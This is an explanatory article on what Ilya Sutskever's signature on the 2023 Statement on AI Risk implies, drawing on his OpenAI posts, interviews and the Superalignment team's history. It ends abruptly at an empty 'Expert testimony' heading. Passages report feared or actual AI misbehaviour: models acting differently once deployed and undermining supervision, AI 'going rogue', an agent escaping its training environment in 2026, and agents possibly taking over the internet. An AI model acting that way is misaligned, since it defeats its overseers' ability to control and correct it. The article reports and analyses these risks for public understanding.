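# Ilya Sutskever's signature on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

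## The statement and how Sutskever's name was recorded on it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk with a list of signatories. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, was among the first to sign. The whole statement is one 22-word sentence that calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sutskever had done as much as almost anyone to build the technology. How much can be inferred about his views on it from his signature depends on what exactly a signer of so short a text agrees to.

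Sutskever earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights). In 2012 he built AlexNet with Hinton and fellow student Alex Krizhevsky. It won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to neural networks. After a few years at Google, he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. By May 2023 he was its chief scientist and a board member. The company had released GPT-4, its newest language model, that March.

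Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes any other permanent ruin of humanity's future, such as a world whose people survive but never regain control of it. People who worry about either risk are mostly thinking of two kinds of AI system that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people and, as OpenAI used the word that year, far more capable than AGI. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and a common fear is that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. Of these terms, only "extinction" appears in the statement, which refers simply to "AI".

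### What a signer agrees to

Anyone who calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" accepts that the risk exists and that people can reduce it. The words "should be a global priority" make this a demand on governments and institutions, though a mild one, since "a" priority can be one of several. The statement then places the risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

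The word "alongside" in the statement makes AI risk a priority together with pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't compare their probabilities. Somebody who thought nuclear war far likelier than an AI catastrophe could sign in good conscience. Many readers took the word to mean more than that. The Center for AI Safety itself used the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) told New York Times readers that the signers considered the risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

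That leaves two claims, that the risk is real enough to act on and that reducing it belongs among the world's priorities. Even these may overstate what some signers meant. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard whose name was on the list by the day after publication, soon explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". CAIS still listed him in October 2024. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later described the statement in modest terms, as "acknowledging AI extinction risks".

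The statement leaves at least five questions open: how likely extinction is, when it might come, what would cause it, what anyone should do about it, and whether companies should keep building more powerful systems in the meantime. The German broadcaster DW, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), noted several of these gaps the day the statement was released, and added that the signers had not said who should be responsible for acting. Comparing the signatories shows the gaps most clearly.

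Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, signed in 2023. Three years later she said the odds of human extinction from AI were "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Hinton, whose name heads the list, has put the odds at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also signed, gives a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. All three could sign the same wording, so Sutskever's signature indicates only that he put the risk above zero, not how far above.

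Views on timing vary as much. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who signed the statement, has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that superintelligent AI is about five years away if nobody intervenes. Ibrahim doubts that anyone can predict what the future will look like.

DW summarised four routes to disaster that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, second on the list, had described shortly before. A malicious person might instruct an AI to do harm. An AI might receive a badly specified goal, or might adopt subgoals of its own that achieve the assigned goal at too great a cost. In the longer term, competition among AI systems might favour selfish behaviour, as natural selection does in animals. These risks call for quite different defences. For example, tighter control over who can use a model would not fix a badly specified goal. A signer may fear one of these risks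 and dismiss the rest.

The signers differ even more sharply on remedies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed government licences for makers of the largest models. Bengio wanted to forbid AI systems, for now, from pursuing goals in the real world. Krueger told the committee that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He wants an international slowdown or pause, and regards the present plan of the AI companies, including the two run by Altman and Amodei, as rolling the dice.

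Of the five questions, whether to keep building AI matters most in Sutskever's case, because building it was his job. A chief scientist who believed that AI could kill everyone might conclude that nobody should make a superintelligence, or that a careful laboratory should make one before a careless laboratory does. The statement is consistent with either conclusion. Sutskever's own answers are in other sources, starting with the posts he wrote with OpenAI colleagues in May and July 2023.

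### Why the text is so short

CAIS deliberately left details out of the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them but shared a general concern. He said CAIS had chosen not to attach a "menu" of some 30 policy proposals because doing so "dilutes the message". He also told Fortune magazine that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

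The idea of a one-sentence statement seems to have come from outside the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Krueger told the Canadian committee that he "initiated" the statement, and CAIS credits him, then at the University of Cambridge, with proposing one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which CAIS sent the week after the statement was published, described the statement as written by CAIS. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the idea and CAIS wrote the text.

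The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put a preamble above the sentence on its *Statement on AI Risk* page, and it is the nearest thing to an official account of what the signatures were for. CAIS wrote there that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It hoped to overcome that obstacle and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find it absurd. Speaking up becomes easier once she sees their names in public and knows that they can see hers. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced such concerns only in private.

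For that purpose, the names matter more than the wording. But the statement was worded to be acceptable to people who disagree, so it reveals little about the views of any one signatory, including Sutskever.

### How the name got there

According to Roose, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. By the day of release, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. According to the press release, CAIS verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact". The public could also sign through a form on the website, where CAIS said it might check people's email addresses or contact them to confirm who they were. CAIS has not published which method it used for Sutskever. A false entry is very unlikely to have stayed up past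 launch day, let alone for years, because he was prominent and his employer's chief executive also signed.

A copy of the page from 31 May 2023 lists Sutskever eighth, as "Co-Founder and Chief Scientist, OpenAI". Each signatory is labelled either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Sutskever has the first label, as do Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, although both run companies. Altman has the second, along with the musician Grimes and a former president of Estonia. The labels evidently sort people by profession, not by how worried they are.

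In the January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, Sutskever is listed tenth. He moved down from eighth because CAIS inserted Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Bill Gates above him, while the names that had been near his stayed in the same order. The insertions show that the names are not listed in order of signing, and CAIS does not explain the order on the page, so Sutskever's position does not support any conclusion about him.

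The 2026 copy also still gives his OpenAI title, although he left the company in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) the following month. It likewise still lists Mira Murati as OpenAI's chief technology officer and Mustafa Suleyman as head of Inflection AI, which he left in 2024. CAIS occasionally revises entries (Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has a new description), but most entries describe people as they were when they signed. The page is good evidence that Sutskever endorsed the sentence in 2023, but it doesn't show a fresh endorsement in 2026, since names stay up unless someone removes them.

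CAIS gave Sutskever more prominence in its press release. Among the notable signatories it listed "the scientists behind famous AI systems such as AlphaGo and every version of GPT", naming David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program, and Sutskever. The description is generous, since Sutskever was one of four authors on the paper that introduced the first GPT and one of many people who worked on the later versions. But it shows why his name mattered to CAIS. A warning about a technology carries more weight when it comes from someone who helped make it, and by May 2023 GPT was the AI system best known to the public.

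The press release contains nothing about Sutskever beyond that line, and Hendrycks is the only signatory it quotes. Roose, Meyer and DW covered the statement on the day it appeared, but none mentions Sutskever by name. None of these sources includes a comment from him on why or when he signed.

### The other signatories from OpenAI

Many of Sutskever's colleagues at OpenAI also signed. The fifty names on the January 2026 page include five people listed under OpenAI: Altman, Murati, Sutskever, and his fellow co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The longer list included at least sixteen people with an OpenAI affiliation by 31 May 2023, and at least thirty by the October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety page. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, had signed by the first of those dates, as had Miles Brundage, the head of policy research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff.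 Mark Chen, then head of frontiers research, appears on the later copy, along with a vice president of engineering and a member of the sales staff. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, signed as a member of OpenAI's board, on which Altman and Sutskever also sat.

This means one can infer less from any single OpenAI name. If Sutskever had signed against the wishes of his chief executive, Sam Altman, he would have taken a risk, and an observer could have inferred conviction from it. But Altman signed too, and his name is four places above Sutskever's. Sutskever may have held the view more strongly than the people around him, but one can't tell from the list.

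### The letter that asked for a pause

Two months earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had published a more demanding open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4. More than a thousand technologists and researchers initially signed it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio. Roose noted that few signers came from the leading laboratories, and Meyer observed that many prominent signers of the CAIS statement had not signed the earlier letter. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Neither Roose nor Meyer names Sutskever among the letter's signatories.

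The pause letter called for a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's own model, so it applied directly to the company's next project. Had Sutskever signed it, he would have been publicly calling for his own laboratory to stop its main work at a known date and for a stated period, and anyone could have checked whether it did. The CAIS statement called for no such halt, so he could sign it and go on training models without contradicting it.

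## What Sutskever wrote with colleagues in May and July 2023

Sutskever co-wrote two longer texts on the same subject in the weeks around the statement. He wrote *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and OpenAI published it on 22 May, eight days before the statement. He wrote *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) with Jan Leike, and OpenAI published it on 5 July, five weeks after the statement. Both are short blog posts, but they cover most of what the statement leaves open.

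### How likely and how soon

The posts add almost nothing about likelihood, and neither contains a probability. In May, Sutskever and two colleagues wrote of "the possibility of existential risk". In July, Sutskever and Leike wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The July wording is closer to the statement because it mentions extinction, while the May post uses only the broader term "existential risk". Some of the press missed this difference. A summary at the top of AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* included the line that superintelligence "might wipe out humanity", although the May post does not contain the word "extinction".

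Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) as earlier technologies whose dangers people had to start addressing before they caused harm. The statement uses a similar pair, nuclear war and pandemics, but those are simply disasters, while nuclear energy and synthetic biology are useful as well as dangerous, and governments mostly regulate them instead of forbidding them.

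In May, Sutskever and his colleagues wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. In July, he and Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". The July date is a few years earlier, and it is for superintelligence itself. It would be a mistake to read much into the difference, because "conceivable" and "could" are both weak words and Sutskever had different co-authors each time. In a footnote to the July post, he and Leike also acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the speed of progress and said they had chosen superintelligence over AGI because it was the harder target.

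### What would cause it

The May post is vague about how superintelligence would cause harm. Sutskever and his colleagues wrote that it would be more powerful than any earlier technology, but a reader could take the danger to be a malicious user, an accident or a machine that escapes control.

Sutskever and Leike were much more specific in July. The main alignment technique of the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who can't follow a long computer program, for example, can't tell whether the AI that wrote it has hidden a flaw in it. People couldn't judge most of what a superintelligence produced, so Sutskever and Leike concluded that existing techniques would not scale. They wrote that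 nobody at OpenAI had a way to control such a system or to prevent it "from going rogue".

In a footnote, they also worried that a model that behaved well in training might behave differently once people were using it, and that a model might learn to detect and undermine its supervision. They listed misuse, disinformation and economic disruption separately, as risks for other OpenAI teams. The July post is therefore mainly about the danger of an AI system with aims that its makers did not intend and could not correct. This suggests that fear of terrorists using chatbots was not Sutskever's main reason for signing the statement.

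### What to do about it

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three proposals in May. One was that the leading developers coordinate, and they sketched two ways to do this. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the best systems grows each year. The proposal did not include a number for this limit or a way to measure capability.

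They also thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. An international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable, presumably because a very large training run is hard to hide. Companies could start adopting such measures voluntarily, and individual countries could follow before any international body existed. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

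The remaining proposal was technical research on making a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question.

Sutskever and his co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences, audits or other heavy regulation. They thought the risks of 2023's AI systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. This position is consistent with a fear of superintelligence in particular, but it also suited OpenAI, which was then selling GPT-4. The co-authors wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world democratically deciding the limits on what AI may do, but admitted that they did not know how to design such a process.

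In the July post, OpenAI announced a team to carry out the proposed research. The Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and Sutskever made the work his core research focus.

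The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the harder problem. To check that this first system was safe, the team would use AI models to help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

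Sutskever and Leike called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success, but they were optimistic because of promising early experiments, better measures of progress, and researchers' ability to study many of the problems in existing models. They wrote that a solution would have to come with evidence that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. If they fell short of high confidence, they hoped their findings would help others to "plan appropriately", but they did not write that OpenAI would then stop.

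### Why build it at all

The posts go furthest beyond the statement in explaining why anyone should build so dangerous a technology. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons. They believed that it would lead to a much better world, with rapid economic growth and help on problems that people have not solved alone. They also believed that trying to stop it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders keeps rising. Preventing superintelligence would therefore take something like a global surveillance regime, they argued, and even that might fail. They concluded that "we have to get it right".

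The argument about surveillance is in some tension with the inspectorate that Sutskever and his colleagues proposed. An authority that could find and restrict every project above a threshold would have much of what it needed to forbid such projects. They could reply that falling costs make a ban harder to maintain, since it would have to reach ever smaller groups with ever less equipment, but falling costs would make inspection harder for the same reason. I think they had an argument against a permanent ban, and a much weaker one against a halt of several years. Their proposed cap on yearly growth shows that they did not object in principle to going slower, as long as everyone did.

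In July, Sutskever and Leike wrote as if superintelligence was coming and the task was to prepare for it. Later that month, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The admission that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence can just as well be a reason to wait until somebody does. The disagreement depends on whether a pause is feasible and how likely four years of research are to succeed.

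### Whose views the posts express

Sutskever was one of three authors in May and one of two in July, and both texts were also company announcements. The May post's acknowledgements list six other people, including Schulman and Zaremba. A co-author may write a passage, argue for it, or merely accept it, and readers can't tell which from the published text.

Altman and Brockman have since provided an example. In an interview on 18 November 2026, Altman said that he and Brockman both considered handing control to AI a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Twelve days later they published a joint post about risks and safeguards.

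Still, Sutskever is the only author of both 2023 posts, which helps a little in identifying his own views. Both posts claim that superintelligence may be near, that it could be catastrophic, and that making it safe is an unsolved technical problem which also calls for new institutions. He probably believed these claims, since he signed them twice within seven weeks, with different co-authors. It is less certain that he held the views that appear only in May, such as support for the yearly cap and the exemption for weaker models. His decision to move his own research to alignment is better evidence of his beliefs than the wording of either post, since it took time that he could have spent on making models more capable.

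### What became of the Superalignment team

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). OpenAI said the change had begun "weeks ago", before the resignations (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Gizmodo (2024), citing Wired, reported that Schulman would lead the research on risks from more powerful models. By late August he had also left, as had several other safety researchers whom Fortune (2024) named.

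Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI also fell short of its computing pledge. Six people familiar with the team's work all said that it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The sources said that Murati, who also signed the statement, was among those involved in these decisions. Neither she nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's request for comment.

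Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the wording was loose and outsiders had no way to check compliance. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge in May 2024. The July post also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with many teams expected to contribute, so work elsewhere in OpenAI might have counted.

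Sutskever's part in the project was even shorter, at under five months. He stopped working at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said he did not direct the team after that. The team published one notable result in December 2023, from experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after the November crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. Several thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win the argument over resources.

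Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in their response and promised to keep raising the level of safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models then under development than on theories about controlling much stronger future models.

### What his co-authors proposed in 2026

Altman and Brockman, who wrote the May 2023 post with Sutskever, returned to its subject on 30 November 2026, long after he had left OpenAI. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold.

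They backed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old post of chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He conceded that the measure is hard to compare between companies, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

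The new proposal resembles the yearly cap of 2023, but it limits how far AI may get ahead of people rather than how fast it may advance. Altman and Brockman also wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding. If they are right, the four-year project that Sutskever and Leike announced in 2023 could have succeeded completely and still not have been enough to keep AI under human control.

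They have also changed their position on stopping. In 2023 they argued, with Sutskever, that preventing superintelligence was close to impossible. In 2026 they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it, though they still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment.

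In their new post in November, Altman and Brockman did not propose the international inspectorate, although Altman had told staff in October that he still leaned towards a body like the IAEA, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Constantin noted that they also did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The September pause counts somewhat against that harsh a verdict, but OpenAI paused voluntarily, and the proposal would not oblige it or anyone else to do so again.

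## What Sutskever said in interviews and talks in 2023 and since

Sutskever also discussed AI risk in several interviews and talks. He named particular dangers and usually mentioned large benefits as well. He does not appear to have given a probability of extinction or mentioned the CAIS statement in any of these appearances.

### Before the statement

His bleakest remarks may also be his earliest. They appear in a short film that the Guardian released in November 2023 but made from older footage, so they predate the statement. He predicted that AI would solve disease and poverty, but also that it would make fake news and cyberattacks much worse and might make dictatorships permanent. He worried most that AI would be indifferent to people. People are fond of animals, he said, but don't ask them before building a road between two cities. He expected AGIs acting on their own behalf to treat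 people in much the same way by default.

That goes further than the statement. A signer only had to accept that a catastrophe was possible, while in the film Sutskever described a bad outcome as the default unless somebody prevented it. He was not forecasting extinction, though, since many of the animals in his comparison would survive the building of a road. He wanted the makers of the first AGIs to give them the right goals, and he wanted countries to build them together, because racing would leave less time for safety. The only probability he discussed was that of AGI arriving soon, which he thought high enough to take seriously.

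In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built the model, and The Verge asked Sutskever why. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. He expected that to change, because at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with such models. His remedy for this kind of misuse was secrecy. He said OpenAI had been wrong to plan on sharing its research, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, although he granted that outsiders could learn useful things by studying the models. These remarks are weaker than the statement. They also show that, eleven weeks before it, he openly acknowledged that commercial rivalry had counted for more than safety in at least one important decision.

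Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how hard alignment would be. Sutskever thought researchers had good ideas for aligning the models of the time, but he "would not underestimate the difficulty" of aligning models that were smarter than people and could misrepresent their intentions. He thought no single test would be enough for such a model. He wanted developers to use a lot of computing power to search for gaps between the behaviour they had tried to teach a model and what it actually did. He also wanted a small, well-understood neural network to examine the inside of a large one. He thought developers should be more confident before releasing a more capable model.

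In the interview, Sutskever declined to say when AGI would arrive. He compared current models to a Tesla that seems to drive itself but is still far from reliable, and said that optimists working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He hoped that after AGI people would stay free to make their own mistakes, with the AGI as a "base safety net". Some might choose to become part AI, an idea he found "very tempting". The interview differs from the statement in focus more than it strengthens or weakens it, since he treated alignment as a hard research problem and said little about what would happen if nobody solved it.

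### His fullest account of 2023

Sutskever gave his most complete description of how superintelligence could go wrong in a conversation with Sven Strohband, which Khosla Ventures released on 17 July 2023 as *What AI is Making Possible*. A blog post, *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, transcribes the seven minutes on safety. The two men probably spoke on about 23 May, a week before CAIS published the statement, because Sutskever said that OpenAI had posted its ideas about superintelligence "yesterday" and described an international body that he and his colleagues had proposed in their May post. The transcriber had assumed that they spoke in July, after the Superalignment announcement. The earlier date makes the talk a good guide to his thinking around the time he signed.

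Sutskever's signature implied that he thought AI might be catastrophic and that public institutions should respond. He expressed both views in the talk. He said that with a technology so powerful, "it becomes obvious that you need to do something about ...", and he supported international standards.

Sutskever feared the AI of some years ahead, "a decade let's say". This would have been hard to guess, since many readers in May 2023 would have thought of ChatGPT. He considered it valid to worry about existing tools, but added, "that's not where I allocate my concern". He wanted rules mainly for systems vastly more powerful than GPT-4.

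Sutskever described three dangers. The best known is misalignment, and he compared it to the safety of a nuclear reactor, which must not melt down even in an earthquake or when somebody drives a truck into it.

Sutskever also warned that people with interests of their own might control the superintelligences, in which case "who knows what's going to happen". This danger includes both misuse and the concentration of power. He hoped that a superintelligence, which would understand reality more deeply than people do, could help to solve the problems it had created. I don't find this convincing as it stands. If its owners fully control the superintelligence, it will help them to get what they want, even at other people's expense. But they no longer control it if it can overrule them for the common good, and the outcome then depends on whether its values are good. Sutskever did not choose between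 these possibilities in the talk, though the transcriber thought he was leaning towards the second, with people and AI working out goals together, and welcomed it.

Sutskever named natural selection as a danger, which nobody could have inferred from his signature. Even if researchers solved alignment, no one wanted to use AI destructively, and everybody enjoyed health and abundance, he said, things would still change, because selection also acts on ideas and organisations. He didn't spell out what would follow, but presumably an arrangement that is good for people could slowly lose out to one that isn't, without anyone making a mistake or meaning harm. He suggested that people might respond by becoming part AI, as the brain-implant company Neuralink hopes to make possible, and then said he didn't know. People could lose their place in the world this way without dying out, so it would be an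 existential risk but not an extinction risk.

Sutskever said that overcoming the dangers of AI would let people create "truly unbelievable lives" for themselves. The statement does not mention any benefits, so readers could not have learned from his signature how much he wanted the technology.

Sutskever did not mention extinction, or even death, in the talk's seven minutes on safety. A listener would have learned a good deal about his fears, but not that he was willing to sign a statement about the risk of extinction.

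### From June to November 2023

On 5 June, six days after CAIS published the statement, Sutskever and Altman appeared together at Tel Aviv University. Gan-El reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist* that when someone asked about an AI escaping its makers' control, Sutskever answered, "Yeah, that’d be pretty bad." He also called it "a big mistake" to build a superintelligence without knowing how to control it. These remarks are far milder than the statement he had just signed, though they may only have been dry understatement.

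He was blunter about misuse, saying that a much more advanced AI could cure all disease or "create a disease much worse than has ever been before". The statement lists pandemics as a separate risk, while Sutskever was describing AI as a possible cause of one. He wanted societies to handle such AI much as they handle other dangerous tools. He also expected a long period of economic uncertainty, with some kind of support to help workers through it.

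At the same event the broadcaster Dror Globerman asked the two men why they were developing AI if they truly believed it endangered humankind. Altman replied that people needed the technology and that stopping it "won't work", according to Israel National News. Sutskever had put his name to much the same argument in the May post.

That summer, after he had moved to the Superalignment team, Sutskever talked more about what an AI should feel. He told TIME, for its 2023 profile of him, that future systems would be much smarter than people and that "we will not be able to understand them". He wanted their makers to imprint values so strongly that the systems would feel towards people as parents feel towards their babies. He used babies as evidence that a weaker being can be safe in the care of a far more capable one. This evidence is limited, because evolution produced parental care and nobody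 knows how to produce it in a machine. Sutskever himself asked how the imprinting works. Parents also make nearly all of a baby's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the hope he had expressed in March that people would remain free to make their own mistakes.

In October he gave a long interview to MIT Technology Review. Mollman's *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (2023) reported from the interview that he thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years, and quoted him as saying it was "obviously important" that any superintelligence "does not go rogue". According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenOpenAI's Chief Scientist* (2023), a translation of the interview, he thought too few leading researchers were working on the problem and said he was working on it for his own sake. Unlike the statement, these remarks give a cause and a rough date, but they don't specify how bad the result would be. He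 also thought AGI could make health care a thousand times cheaper and better, cure diseases and solve global warming.

His TED talk, *The exciting, perilous journey toward AGI*, was recorded a few weeks before the OpenAI board tried to remove Altman and seems to have been the most hopeful of his public appearances that year. Its official summary describes an "optimistic case" that unprecedented collaboration would make AGI safe and beneficial. Sutskever had joined the statement's other signers in asking the world to make the risk a priority, and he was now arguing that people would cooperate to deal with it.

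He may have been more worried in private. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, reported that in 2023 he had talked to staff about building a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. This account is secondhand. A bunker would also be poor protection against a superintelligence, so it is hard to tell which danger he had in mind or how serious he was.

### His position in 2025 and 2026

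After leaving OpenAI and co-founding SSI in 2024, Sutskever returned to the reactor comparison. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quoted him as saying that SSI meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the moderation of online content. That September, he said SSI's first product would be the safe superintelligence itself, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever*.

He spoke to a much wider audience in June 2025, when he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto. The Decoder reported his argument that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. He expected AI eventually to do "all the things that we can do". Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still quoting that line fifteen months later in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*. Shimabukuro (2025) summarised his advice as using AI firsthand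 and getting a feel for what is coming. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Ilya Sutskever speech on receiving honorary degree from University of Toronto* (2025) captioned one clip with the claim that AI poses humanity's greatest challenge ever. If the caption is accurate, he was ranking AI above pandemics and nuclear war, which the statement does not do, although "challenge" is much vaguer than "extinction".

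Sutskever went into more detail in November 2025, when Patel asked him in *Ilya Sutskever* how SSI would make superintelligence go well. He replied that "the whole problem is the power", and that a powerful enough system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that "we might not like the results". In 2023 he had mostly worried instead about AI with the wrong goals or the wrong owners.

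Sutskever had also changed his mind about the right goal, and now thought companies should build an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He expected this to be easier than making it care about people alone, because the AI would itself be sentient, and people seem to empathize with animals using the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI with this goal might give people little weight. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He then said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but he was "not sure" how. This idea resembles the yearly limit in the May 2023 post and is no more detailed.

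He had become less definite about timing. He estimated that an AI that learns as well as a person and goes on to surpass people was 5 to 20 years away, which means it would arrive between 2030 and 2045. The decade he had mentioned in 2023 falls within that range. He also expected the methods then in use to keep improving for a while and then "peter out".

He stressed that he had come to place more importance on deploying AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. This made him less sure that SSI should release nothing before superintelligence. But he had not returned to being open about methods, and he declined to discuss one of his main technical ideas in detail.

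As in 2023, he feared that things could start well and then slowly change. He repeated the Buddhist saying that change is the only constant, and again suggested that people might have to become part AI. He said that if everyone simply had an AI to earn money and deal with politics for them, they would no longer be participants in their own world. He had once found merging with AI very tempting, but now said, "I don’t like this solution".

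Sutskever also predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety and fierce competitors would work together on it. Events in 2026 partly fit this prediction. In September, Choe reported in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Choe also described AI systems solving problems beyond human capacity, so there was little sign yet of progress petering out. But Amodei's alarm was not new, since he had also signed the 2023 statement. A safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week also wrote that many colleagues felt their companies were still "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

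## How observers read the signature

Hardly anyone in 2023 wrote specifically about Sutskever's signature. Commentators mostly discussed the signers as a group, and when they singled someone out, it was usually Altman. They explained the signatures in four ways: experts were reporting what they knew, developers were contradicting themselves, companies were advertising or lobbying, or the signers were afraid. More than one can be true, since a person can fear AI, build it anyway and profit from saying so. Sutskever was a researcher rather than a chief executive, so some of what people wrote about the group may not apply to him.

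### Expert testimony

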